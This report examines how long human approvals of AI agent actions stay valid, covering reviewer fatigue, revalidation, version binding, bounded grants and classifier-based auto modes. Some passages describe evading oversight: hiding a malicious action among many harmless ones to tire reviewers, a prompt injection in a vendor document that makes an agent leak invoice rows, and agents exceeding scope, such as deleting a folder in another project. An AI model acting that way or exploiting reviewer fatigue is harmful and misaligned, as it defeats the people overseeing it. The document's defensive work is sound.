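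The best intervals are sometimes unequal. In that example the machine becomes more likely to fail with age, so the optimal schedule has the first inspection after 123 hours, the second 77 hours later and the third 70 hours after that. Kaio and Osaki find that even at a constant failure rate, the first interval should be longer than the rest if inspections can miss a failure, because a later interval may begin with a fault that the last inspection missed. Likewise, a grant that an inattentive engineer has just renewed deserves less trust than one she has just given after careful thought.

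### Why the models disagree about poor reviewers

In the single-action model, the engineer gets one more look before the damage is done. If she is bad at noticing drift, that look is worth less, so the system should wait longer before asking for it. With the standing grant, the harm continues until she notices, and a poor reviewer can make up for some of her misses by reviewing more often. This works only if later reviews have a real chance of catching what she missed earlier and frequent requests don't make her much worse at reviewing.

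#### Are the reviews independent?

In the standing-grant model, each renewal is an independent attempt with the same chance of success. Statistical Engineering's *Repeated Inspections* calls a similar assumption a widespread misconception. If one inspection finds 90% of flaws, two will find 99% only if the second is independent of the first, which is doubtful when somebody looks at the same object twice.

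A detection rate of 17% could mean that everyone notices each problem 17% of the time, or that 17% of problems are obvious to the reviewer and she never notices the rest. In the second case, renewals shorten the harm only from the obvious problems, which she catches at the next renewal, on average T/2 hours later. The part of the cost that depends on the interval becomes c/T + hλqT/2, and the best interval is √(2c/(hλq)).

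| Detection rate | Best interval if every look is independent | Best interval if she always gives the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 0.17 | 37 minutes | 4 hours 51 minutes |
| 0.05 | 19 minutes | 8 hours 57 minutes |

If the engineer gives the same answer every time, the models no longer conflict, because worse reviewing then lengthens the interval for a standing grant too.

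Repeated inspections probably help, but less than they would if their results were independent. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Reliability and Effectiveness of Repeated Inspections*, used electrical probes to look for simulated cracks in a titanium alloy plate of the kind used in aviation. They model the results as correlated rather than independent, but still recommend repeated inspections. Statistical Engineering goes further, saying that repeats won't improve the chance of finding a flaw at all. That seems too strong, since someone who was distracted on Monday may well be paying attention on Tuesday.

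Anthropic's trial can't settle this question for approvals because it included only one dangerous command per tester. A company could make the reviews more independent by sending alternate renewals to a second engineer, but both engineers may miss the same thing if they read the same uninformative screen.

#### Does the detection rate fall as requests multiply?

The 37-minute answer also assumes that the engineer's detection rate stays at 0.17 when she renews the grant three times as often. If halving the interval halves her detection rate, asking more often gains nothing. Suppose she notices drift 17% of the time with a two-hour interval and 8.5% of the time with a one-hour interval. With the shorter interval, she handles twice as many requests, yet drift lasts 11.3 hours on average instead of 10.8.

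If halving the interval lowers the detection rate by less than half, renewing approvals more often still shortens the harm, but by less than the simple model predicts. The company then has to decide whether the smaller benefit is worth the extra requests.

The decline could be that steep for busy reviewers. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed about 1.27 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine, that medical software showed to 112 primary care clinicians. The typical clinician saw 3.2 reminders per patient visit. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one.

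At that rate, two extra reminders roughly halve acceptance. A clinician who goes from one reminder per visit to two would act on 40% more reminders, but one who goes from four to eight would act on only about half as many as before, if the pattern holds that far. On these numbers, the effect of an extra request depends on how many the person already gets.

About a quarter of the reminders were repeats for the same patient within a year, and acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in that share. This is a concern for re-approvals, which are repeats by definition. Total workload had no clear effect, however, and acceptance of newly introduced reminders didn't steadily decline over the following months.

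Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians instead of varying the number of reminders each one received, so differences between their patients may explain some of the pattern. Clinicians also often have good reasons to dismiss a reminder, so acceptance does not measure whether they made the right decision. The study therefore makes a steep decline plausible but does not show that a shorter validity window would cause it.

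When renewals are more frequent, each one is also less likely to follow new drift. With λ at 0.01, new drift precedes about 2% of two-hour renewals but only 0.6% of 37-minute ones. People tend to miss rare targets, though this effect may depend on feedback. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of road hazards in which rarity made people miss more hazards only when they learned whether their answers were right. Approvers seldom learn that, so the problem may be smaller for them than in the laboratory.

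### A simulated reviewer who tires

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulates a reviewer whose detection rate falls as the number of requests rises. The test set contains 125 coding-agent actions, chosen to include many hard cases. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block, and counts the last two groups as dangerous. A guard program scores each action's risk from 0 to 100, lets low-scoring actions through and sends the rest to the simulated reviewer.

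The reviewer's reliability after ℓ reviews is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points per review until it reaches 20% at the 65th, and it stays there.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that pass at that share | Dangerous actions that pass if the guard escalates everything |
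|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, the best policy sends the reviewer about 80 of the 125 actions. Escalating the other 45 would use up the reviewer's attention on actions the guard rates as less risky, so the reviewer would miss more of the dangerous ones.

An attacker can exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. If the guard escalates 88% of routine actions, using 50 harmless ones gives the attacker a 40% chance of success. If the guard escalates 26%, the attack always fails with fewer than about 100 harmless actions.

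Turan assumed this decline and did not measure it in people, as the paper acknowledges. The simulation shows what would happen if reviewers tired this way. If reviewers never tired, escalating everything would be safest.

The assumed numbers are also generous to the simulated reviewer, who is perfect when fresh. Even when exhausted, the reviewer catches 20% of dangerous actions, more than Anthropic's testers did early in a session. The guard is weak, because it has to escalate nearly all the safe actions to avoid missing dangerous ones.

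Turan's simulation has no validity windows, but re-approvals would use the same review capacity as original requests. If the engineer can review 25 requests well in a day and gets 20 original ones, she has room for five re-approvals. A sixth would start to weaken her reviews, unless she can recover during the day, which the formula doesn't account for.

### Intervals that suit the task

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) looks for the best places to stop an agent during a long task, with the aim of saving the user's time. If an early mistake goes unnoticed until the end, the user has to search through every step to find it, and the agent has to redo the work that followed. Checking every step avoids this but also takes time.

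One method works backwards from the end of the task and calculates the best next check from each point. In one example, an agent takes five steps with success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Once the user has confirmed the first step, the best plan is to check after the second, third and fifth, because the fourth is reliable enough not to need its own check.

In a test of the method, 48 people supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, the intermediate checks reduced the average completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 preferred them.

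The model assumes that the user's check is always correct. In the researchers' preliminary study, people failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials. The model also assumes that the agent can redo a failed step, so it suits image editing better than payments or deletions.

How well the agent is doing also affects how often to check it. *Cadence* (2026) tested an automatic monitor that inspects a coding agent at fixed intervals and gives it guidance. On 155 tasks that the agent had failed without help, it succeeded 23.87% of the time when inspected every three steps and 14.19% when inspected every 15. On 145 tasks that it had solved alone, its success rate stayed above 88% at every interval. The monitor is software and doesn't get tired, so there may be no single best interval even without approval fatigue.

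### Leases in shared file systems

Computer scientists faced a similar choice in the 1980s. When several computers share files, each can work faster by keeping its own copy, but the copy may go out of date. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed that the central file server grant each computer a lease, a right to use its copy for a limited time without checking. After the lease expires, the computer must check with the server before using the file again.

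If a computer reads a file *R* times per second on average and the lease lasts *t* seconds, the computer needs 1/(1 + *Rt*) as many checks as it would without leases. Gray and Cheriton measured 0.864 reads per second while a computer was recompiling a large program. At that rate, a ten-second lease reduced the messages needed to keep copies up to date to about 10% of the original number. Total server traffic was only 4.5% higher than with a lease that never expired. By the same formula, a 30-second lease would have cut those messages to about 4%, so most of the reduction came in the first few seconds. Real file use came in bursts, which made short leases work even better than the formula predicted.

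Standing grants should behave similarly. Suppose an agent needs the same permission six times an hour, at random moments, over an eight-hour day. If it asks every time, the engineer gets 48 requests. A one-hour grant reduces this to about seven, and an eight-hour grant to about one. Extending the grant from one hour to eight eliminates only about six more requests, so a company can avoid most of the interruptions without giving permission for the whole day.

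Gray and Cheriton recommend setting the length separately for each file. A file that many computers keep changing might get no lease, while the server can keep extending leases on widely used programs that rarely change. They also warn that a very short lease can be worse than none, because a lease that expires before the computer can use it delays others without saving any checks. An approval window shorter than the job's wait in a queue has the same flaw, since the approval expires before the agent can use it.

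The comparison with leases doesn't hold for drift. While a lease is in force, nobody may change the file without the leaseholder's agreement, so the copy can't become outdated, but a long lease may keep other people waiting to make changes. An approval doesn't prevent changes, so customers can sign in and prices can rise while it is valid. A system could perhaps lock the 400 customer records for the two minutes before a deletion, but it could hardly keep customers out of their accounts until Monday.

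The internet's system for looking up addresses is a closer match. Gray and Cheriton describe how its servers give each answer a lifetime, and computers reuse the answer until it expires. The address may change before then, so other mechanisms have to detect and correct outdated answers.

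## Can an approval expire when conditions change instead of when time runs out?

Yes, an approval can expire when conditions change if someone has listed the conditions in advance and software can observe them. The approval can lapse within seconds if a condition fails, or last for weeks if nothing relevant changes. In controlled tests, automatic checks of the listed conditions stopped nearly every stale action that researchers set up. These checks miss any condition that nobody listed, and a check that reacts to every small change sends the person many new requests.

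### Checking again before the action runs

Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, give an example of revalidation. A team may spend 10 credits in any 24 hours and has already spent 9. An agent asks to transfer one more, and the request goes to a manager for review. While the manager is deciding, a second agent transfers a credit from a different account, which brings the total to 10. The manager then approves the first transfer. If the system acts on the approval alone, the team ends up at 11 credits. If the system checks the budget again first, it refuses the transfer despite the approval.

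The transfer fitted the budget when the request arrived, so the manager made no mistake. The budget then changed while the request was pending, and a validity window doesn't cover that period.

Ordinary database safeguards can miss this conflict too, because the two transfers change different accounts and share only the budget. In one of Peng and Wu's tests, 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50. A policy engine that received the current total with each request let through an average of about 81, because other transfers went through between its check and the payment. Peng and Wu's system, which keeps the check and the payment together, let through exactly 50.

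### Reserving the budget during the review

Refusing the transfer protects the budget but wastes the manager's decision. When Peng and Wu tested a case in which a competing transfer always used the budget first, revalidation voided every pending approval. The agent would then have to ask again, and another transfer might use the budget before its own went through.

A reservation avoids this by setting one credit aside when the first request goes to the manager. The second agent's transfer fails immediately, and the first agent's can go ahead once the manager approves it. A hold is similar but makes the second agent wait for the manager's decision. Both methods kept every approval valid in the same test.

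Reservations slow other users' transfers. With 64 teams sharing the system, 12.4% of unrelated transfers finished during the one-second review under reservations, compared with 18% under plain revalidation. Peng and Wu attribute the slowdown to queues and database overhead in the prototype. An unanswered request also holds a credit for as long as it waits, so a reservation needs its own time limit.

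Reservations suit budgets, stock and seats. They don't help with the customer records, because nobody can reserve a customer's inactivity.

### Tying an approval to a version

Many systems give each file, record or policy a revision number that goes up with every change. In version binding, the approval includes that number, and the system refuses the action if the number has changed since the approval.

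Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, show what can happen when an approval stays valid after conditions change. They ran live language models on DSH, an approval system for agents. One session read a file and queued a change to it for approval. A second session then got approval for a different change and saved it, which created a new revision of the file. When DSH released the first session's change, it checked who was asking, the file's path, the type of operation and the version of the permission, and all four were in order. It did not check the file's revision, so the first session overwrote the newer contents.

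Only one live run reached this situation, so the experiment shows that the overwrite is possible but not how common it is. The researchers then constructed 300 cases, 160 with outdated changes and 140 with valid ones. Without a revision check, every outdated change overwrote newer work. Adding the check blocked all of them and still let every valid change through.

#### Why honouring cancellations is not enough

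DSH already blocked queued changes that a person had cancelled or rejected. But in the overwrite, nobody had cancelled anything. The first user still wanted the change, and the second user had no reason to withdraw somebody else's approval. The file had changed, but the permission hadn't. Software that checks only for cancellations can therefore pass every cancellation test and still fail whenever the target of an approved action changes.

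A revision check has the opposite weakness, because it misses an owner's withdrawal of approval when the target stays the same. Santos-Grueiro tested this with coding agents that had permission to publish their work until the owner revoked it. Checking only the target's version let through all 12 publications, while checking the permission as well let none through. In 11 of 12 runs where the agent wasn't told of the revocation, it responded to the refusal by publishing to a test environment, for which it had separate permission. The instructions had named this fallback, so the refusal didn't have to end the task or lead to another request.

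Both checks must also pass for the same approval. Suppose one engineer approves version 7 of the deletion list. The list then changes to version 8, and a colleague approves it but later withdraws that approval. Software that runs the checks separately will find that the first approval is still in force and that the second covers the current version, even though no approval in force covers version 8.

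#### Versions of the agent's permissions

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* applies version binding to an agent's permissions. In its trading example, an agent gets authorization for an order under permission state 41. While the order waits in a queue, new evidence leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit, which advances the state to 42. When the order reaches the front of the queue, the system rejects it because it still carries the number 41, even though nobody has cancelled the order or edited a policy.

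The design also allows a second number for the conditions of a single action, such as a required approval. These conditions can change while the agent's general permissions stay the same. The tests used one prototype with a simulated broker, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of work.

### Deciding which changes matter

A revision number shows that something changed, but not whether the change matters. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes an £80 refund under a £100 limit. Each change in the table advances a revision number, but only the last three undermine the refund.

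| Change before the refund goes out | Is the refund still justified? | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | Yes | Updates the name and continues |
| The limit falls to £90 | Yes | Continues |
| The product turns out not to be defective | No | Tells the agent to plan again |
| The limit falls to £50 | No | Blocks the refund |
| Another worker pays the refund | No | Blocks the refund |

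Lyu and colleagues therefore store the conditions that justify the action, such as "the amount is no higher than the limit". When something changes, the system rechecks only the conditions that depend on it. In their tests, a rule that started over after any version change discarded all 84,000 pending actions for which the changes were harmless. The selective check kept all of them, and neither method let an invalid action through. The researchers wrote the rules themselves and repeated 15 cases thousands of times, so the tests show that the software follows its rules but not how often changes are harmless in practice.

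The difference grows with the size of the job. Suppose each of the 400 customer records has a 0.5% chance per day of a harmless edit, such as a corrected address, and the deletion runs three days after the approval:

- If the approval depends on a single version number for the whole list, there is a better than 99% chance that at least one edit has voided it.
- If it depends on a separate number for each record, about six records need a new approval, and the agent can delete the other 394.
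- If it depends on the conditions that matter, such as no sign-in for two years and no legal hold, the harmless edits void nothing.

Bhadane and colleagues use a stricter rule. Their controller records every fact behind an approval, and if any of them changes, the permission to proceed is permanently void, even if the old value later returns. The rule held up one of 15 problem-free cases because the amount had changed, although it stayed within the same limit. Checking the condition instead, as Lyu and colleagues do, would have avoided that. The stricter rule makes sense where the change itself is suspicious. If a supplier's bank account number changes and then changes back an hour later, a careful person would want to know why before paying.

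#### Does revalidation mean more requests?

Bhadane and colleagues also compared their controller, on 42 scripted cases, with one that never rechecked a case after deciding it. Of the 23 actions that should not have gone ahead, 15 took effect under the other controller and one under theirs. Theirs required more human attention, sending a person 14 requests instead of five, out of 43 proposed actions.

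The comparison favours revalidation, because almost any later check would do better than none. Even so, the extra requests are a better use of the reviewer's attention than those a short window produces. Nearly all the extra requests came from cases with a real problem, so they should raise the share of requests that the reviewer ought to refuse.

Making approvals expire when conditions change depends on monitoring only the relevant facts. In five further cases, the researchers added 10 to 20 irrelevant events while an action was waiting. A controller that treated every change as relevant ran 74 rechecks and needlessly voided five approvals. The controller that monitored only the recorded facts ran no rechecks and voided no approvals.

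### Closing the gap between the check and the action

Revalidation leaves its own time-of-check to time-of-use gap, because conditions can change between the recheck and the action. Making the two a single operation closes this gap. In the customer database, the delete command can include the condition that the record is still at revision 12. If it isn't, the database refuses the command.

Expiring an approval when conditions change is harder if the relevant facts are in different systems. Lyu and colleagues changed the policy between the recheck and the refund. When the final command checked only whether the order's version had changed, all 100 refunds went out even though the new policy didn't allow them. Checking the policy's version as well made the command reject all 100.

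If the legal department keeps its list of holds in separate software, the customer database can't make that comparison alone. The legal department's software could guarantee that no hold will be added during the few seconds the deletion takes, or the company could accept the risk of missing a hold added in that time. Lyu and colleagues recommend blocking irreversible actions when no such guarantee is available.

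Conditions can also change after the command leaves the company. The one bad action that Bhadane and colleagues failed to prevent was valid when it was sent, but the facts changed before the outside system finished processing it. The remedy was compensation afterwards.

### Estimating how long an approval will stay sound

Checking the current state isn't always possible, or may take too long. The Freshness-Bounded Shield, which Shraga and colleagues propose, estimates an approval's lifetime from earlier readings. It divides the distance from the safety limit by the recent change per step:

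lifetime = (distance from the limit) / (average recent change per step)

Suppose a sensor network may lose at most 0.10 of its data packets. The current loss is 0.04, and it has recently changed by about 0.01 per step. The loss is 0.06 below the limit, so the approval lasts for six steps. If the action arrives after eight steps, the system doesn't use the approval. If the loss had been changing by only 0.005 per step, the approval would have lasted 12 steps, and the system could still have used it after eight.

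The full rule sets a maximum lifetime and a minimum value for the recent change, so that an approval still expires if the reading happens to stay constant. It calculates the average by weighting the latest change at 10% and the previous average at 90%.

The estimate is only a rule of thumb. The average is slow to reflect faster changes in conditions, and a move away from the limit counts the same as a move towards it. If packet loss jumps by 0.07 in the first step after the approval, it passes the limit while the estimate still allows five more steps.

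#### How well did the estimate work?

Shraga and colleagues tested the rule with a delay of eight steps in the five simulators they had used to measure how often verdicts change. Between 0% and 1.8% of the approvals that the rule let through had expired by the time the agent acted, compared with 3.4% to 24.7% without the rule.

| Simulated system | No lifetime rule | Distance from the limit only | Recent change only | Freshness-Bounded Shield |
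|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaIoT | 24.0% | 0% | 23.9% | 0% |
| SimTune | 24.7% | 0% | 24.0% | 0% |
| mRUBiS | 13.8% | 0% | 8.9% | 1.8% |
| SWITCH | 6.8% | 0% | 6.7% | 0% |
| SimDex | 3.4% | 0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

These percentages favor cautious rules, because a rule that rejects almost everything also lets through almost no expired approvals. The paper does not report how often each rule wrongly blocked sound actions. The nearest substitute is the average reward, a measure of system performance, which the researchers compared only in DeltaIoT. The reward was −960 both without a lifetime rule and with the Freshness-Bounded Shield. It fell to −1,050 with the rule that used only distance and to −1,200 with a fixed deadline.

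The fixed deadline did worst, but the comparison may be unfair. A deadline distinguishes approvals only by their age, so if every action in that test arrived eight steps late, as the set-up suggests, any shorter deadline would reject all of them and any longer one would reject none.

Holding back an action can also do harm, for example when the action is a repair. The result therefore depends partly on what the system does instead, and the reward comparison covers only one alternative.

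The rule works only with a number that moves gradually towards a known limit. A budget often fits. If a team has spent $7,000 of $10,000 and spends about $500 an hour, an approval for a small purchase might last almost six hours. The rule doesn't work for the customer records, because a single sign-in resets two years of inactivity to zero, and a legal hold is either in place or not.

### When the agent itself has changed

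The checks so far concern the action and its surroundings. Zhang and Zhang ask whether an old grant remains valid after the agent or its task has changed, which they call the continuity question. They answer that each grant should fix two things when the person gives it.

The first is the list of changes that the grant survives, called the transition envelope. If any other kind of change occurs, the system suspends the grant before the agent's next action, even if that action is trivial. The second is a ceiling on what the agent may do under the grant. The agent can't raise the ceiling by getting good results, and only a new grant from the person can replace it.

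Below the ceiling, the agent's permissions can move. If *B* is the ceiling and *P* is the set of actions that the system proposes to allow at the moment, the agent may do only what is in both:

allowed now = P ∩ B

Suppose the engineer gives the agent a one-year grant whose ceiling covers marking, archiving and deleting inactive customer records. At first, the agent may only mark them. After a month of correct work, the system also allows deletion, and it can withdraw that permission at any time. It can't let the agent email customers, because the ceiling doesn't cover email.

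The engineer has also specified that the grant stays valid after bug fixes but not after the agent gets new tools. In June, somebody gives the agent a tool with internet access, so the system suspends the grant. The agent's next action would only have been to mark a record, which the ceiling alone would have allowed, but the engineer never evaluated an agent that could send the records elsewhere.

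Zhang and Zhang warn against relying on evidence the agent produces itself. If the agent runs the tests that determine whether it gets more permissions, someone who manipulates the agent may be able to manipulate the tests too. The engineer should therefore choose a ceiling she could accept if the agent used all of it immediately, unless an independent evaluator controls the expansion.

The list of permitted changes is as hard to get right as the conditions on a refund. A fingerprint of the agent's entire state would catch every change, but the agent could then void its own grant just by saving a note. A check of its tools alone wouldn't detect that it had moved from testing software to publishing it. The ceiling works only if the controlling software can determine what an action will actually do. For example, an updated tool might keep its name but start sending data to another company.

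### What condition checks miss

The main weakness is that somebody has to decide which conditions to check. In 1%, 5% or 10% of trials with an invalid action, Lyu and colleagues deliberately removed the link to the one condition that mattered. About the same share of invalid actions then went through. The experiment's design made this result almost certain, but it shows that the system had no other safeguard when the list of conditions was incomplete.

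For the customer deletion, the engineer might list sign-ins, legal holds and the state of the last backup. If the company then adopts a new rule on how long it keeps customer data, every check can pass while the deletion breaks the rule. People will probably think of problems they have had before and miss unfamiliar ones. When it is unclear which facts mattered, Lyu and colleagues suggest treating everything the agent read as relevant. That catches more changes but requires more rechecks, and it still leaves out facts the agent never read.

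A complete list doesn't help if the system doesn't learn about the change. Suppose the legal department sends its 11:30 request by email, and nobody enters it in the database until 15:00. The deletion at 14:00 still passes every check. Bhadane and colleagues exclude such delayed updates from their guarantee, along with changes made directly in a database without going through the controller. Peng and Wu's guarantee likewise depends on every relevant change passing through the system.

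A check can also fail to run. The software that Lyu and colleagues built blocked the action in all three tests where a check was unavailable. Blocking is sensible for a deletion, but if the legal department's system goes down overnight, the engineer may find a long queue of requests in the morning.

Revalidation also doesn't improve the original decision. If the engineer approved the list without reading it and nothing has changed since, the deletion still runs. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and a later check for changed conditions would have allowed those commands too.

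### Why a time limit is still useful

A time limit eventually stops a stale approval without requiring anyone to predict what will change. It works even if the cause was a forgotten condition, an unrecorded email or a change of mind that the person never mentioned. Zhang, Jing and colleagues explain that it can't replace checking whether conditions have changed, because a short limit rejects approvals from people who take time to review a request, while a long one lets through conflicts that arise within seconds.

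Condition-based expiry and time limits work well together. In Zhang and colleagues' design, an approval ends as soon as the state of the task, the plan or the current policy changes, the approval has been used once, or its expiry time passes. Peng and Wu treat a maximum age for requests as a separate rule that a company can add to revalidation.

With good checks, the time limit can be longer. Suppose they catch nine out of ten drifts, leaving a tenth as many. In the earlier model of a single irreversible action with a $10,000 loss and a detection rate of 0.17, the best window grows from 7 minutes to about 70. For the standing grant, where the interval depends on the square root of the drift rate, it grows from 37 minutes to just under two hours. Both figures assume that the engineer notices the remaining drift as well as she did before. She may be worse at it, since her screen probably shows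 the same facts the software has already checked.

A standing grant may also need a limit on the number of actions. Zhang and Zhang limit each grant this way, though they note that a company could add a deadline. In one hour, an agent can do very little or delete thousands of records, depending on how fast it works. A limit of one week or 400 deletions, whichever comes first, would restrict both how long the engineer's decision stands and how much damage the agent could do before she looks again.

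## Can fewer approvals protect better than frequent ones?

Fewer approvals can protect better than frequent ones if the remaining requests cover most of the dangerous actions and people read them more carefully. A company can reduce the number of requests by asking only about actions with serious consequences, having a person approve a whole plan or a class of actions within limits, or letting software decide routine cases.

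| Method | What the person approves | How long it holds | What triggers a new request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | one high-consequence action | for that action | the next high-consequence action |
| Plan approval | a described course of work | until the agent finishes or changes the plan | a departure from the plan, if anyone notices it |
| Bounded class | any action within stated limits | until a limit runs out or the person withdraws it | an action outside the limits |
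| Automated decisions | the use of software as the reviewer | until the person switches it off | repeated blocks, or a need the software can't settle |

### Asking only about high-consequence actions

With risk tiers, a company sorts actions in advance and sends only the dangerous ones to a person. AWS recommends sorting by the type of action and the resource it affects, and by signals such as the time of day, the frequency of requests and recent anomalies. A deletion might therefore need one reviewer at noon but two at 03:00 after a burst of similar requests.

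AWS advises against leaving the job of sorting actions by risk to a language model that reads the same untrusted content as the agent. Hidden instructions in a document could cause the model to rate a dangerous action as harmless, so fixed rules should determine the final rating.

Risk tiers fail when a harmful result comes from steps that each look routine. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals from some invoices. A malicious note in a vendor's document leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The company allows the agent to send email, and the auditor is an approved recipient, so a rule that checks only this step would not flag it.

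### Approving a plan once

A plan shows the person several steps together, before the agent has done any of them. Claude Code users reject plans much more often than individual requests, though this doesn't show that they catch more dangerous actions. Later checks can also compare the agent's actions with the approved plan. If the plan says "send summary totals", sending a file of raw invoice rows clearly departs from it.

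Software can't easily detect such departures, because people and agents write plans in ordinary language. A plan to "clean up inactive customers" may or may not cover deleting their backups. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

Even an agent that follows the plan exactly can do something the person didn't expect. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to remove temporary build files and recompile a program. Each project defines the usual command for itself, so with the same written plan, the command deletes only those files in one project but also deletes the source code and its history in another.

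When a whole plan is approved at the start, the approval is oldest at the last step. If an engineer approves a three-day clean-up on Monday and the deletion comes on Thursday, the approval is three days old when it matters most. She could instead approve the plan on Monday and the deletion separately on Thursday. The agent would then ask her twice, rather than before every command.

### Approving a bounded class of actions

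Many agents use email, files and other services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Users can often choose "always allow" for an MCP tool, but this approves everything the tool can do. Someone who chooses "always allow" when an agent asks to search the sales folder may also have allowed it to search their private files.

Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, built ConLeash to offer narrower choices. It describes each tool call by four properties:

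- where the input comes from
- where the output goes
- how sensitive the data is
- what the call does, such as reading, writing or deleting

Together these form the call's boundary, φ. If the user has approved a boundary φ′, ConLeash allows a new call without asking when

φ ⊑ φ′

which means that the new call is no broader than the approved one in any of the four properties. Suppose a user allows reading in the sales folder. Reading another file there needs no request, but reading a file elsewhere does, and so does deleting a file in the sales folder. Users can also set absolute rules, such as never emailing files from outside the project. These rules override every approval, and ConLeash still applies them if the agent compresses a file before sending it.

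#### How well did ConLeash work?

Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 sequences of tool calls. It let through 98.3% of the harmless calls and caught 99.4% of those that should have led to a request or a block. A language model wrote the sequences, and the researchers worked out the correct answers from the same kind of boundaries ConLeash uses. The result therefore mainly shows that ConLeash applies its own rules accurately.

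They also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers at two companies. Of the 1,435 tool calls, 291 crossed a boundary, and ConLeash caught 278 of them. "Always allow" caught none, and Claude Code's auto mode caught six. Li and colleagues point out that auto mode checks whether an action is dangerous, not whether it goes beyond an earlier approval. Many crossings may have been harmless, but one agent deleted a folder in a different project from the one it was working on. Stopping those 278 calls would still interrupt the agent on almost one call in five.

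Sixteen people then tried both ConLeash and ordinary approval requests. They chose a lasting approval in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% with ordinary requests, and 15 of the 16 preferred ConLeash. Its approvals were narrower, so people could grant a lasting one without giving the agent access to a whole tool. The main results cover people's choices and preferences, not how often they refused a harmful action.

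ConLeash cannot express a time limit such as "allow for today". Its boundaries also don't check whether the facts behind an action still hold. If the engineer allows deletions from the table of inactive customers, the agent can delete a customer who signed in yesterday without crossing the boundary, so revalidation would still have to catch that.

### Letting software decide routine cases

#### Sandboxes

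A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes Claude Code's sandbox, which restricts commands' access to files and the network. The user sets the boundary once, and the agent asks for approval only when it needs something outside that boundary.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84% in the company's internal use. That figure doesn't show whether sandboxing reduced harm. A sandboxed agent can still delete everything in its working folder, and a sandbox is inconvenient when the work needs outside services. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because users have to configure each new capability.

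#### How auto mode decides

Auto mode needs less configuration because a classifier reviews actions in the person's place. It doesn't review all of them:

- Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead, as do actions that a narrow user rule allows.
- Edits to files inside the project go ahead, because developers can inspect them later in the project's version history.
- The classifier reviews the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

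The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. A fast first stage leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders only what the first flagged. Both see the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. This prevents a persuasive agent, or hidden instructions in a web page, from influencing the decision, but the classifier also can't tell whether the agent looked up or invented the name of a job it tries to cancel.

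When the classifier blocks an action, the agent first looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user. Auto mode also suspends broad saved rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let commands bypass the classifier.

In tests of the spring 2026 version, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents. Anthropic treats these blocks as false alarms. The classifier missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, it accepted "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the code's history. Sometimes it relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action. A person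 can also misjudge how far an approval extends.

#### Production data and attack tests

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

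Users chose their own mode rather than being randomly assigned one, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes production work, so manual sessions may have involved more dangerous tasks. The comparison also included only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose people run 10,000 sessions in each mode. If the systems flag 100 manual sessions, 6.3% is about six harmful ones. If they flag 400 auto mode sessions, 2.4% is about ten. Auto mode would then have a lower percentage but more harmful sessions, and Anthropic's figures don't rule this out. A randomized trial on similar tasks would be much more convincing.

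Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across both the seen and unseen attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The results on unseen attacks are better evidence, because Anthropic could have fitted the classifier to the attacks it knew. Neither miss rate applies to ordinary use, where most failures are not deliberate attacks.

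In another test that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material the agents read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average when the same models ran without approval checks, so the test is weak evidence about the classifier itself.

#### Ambiguous instructions

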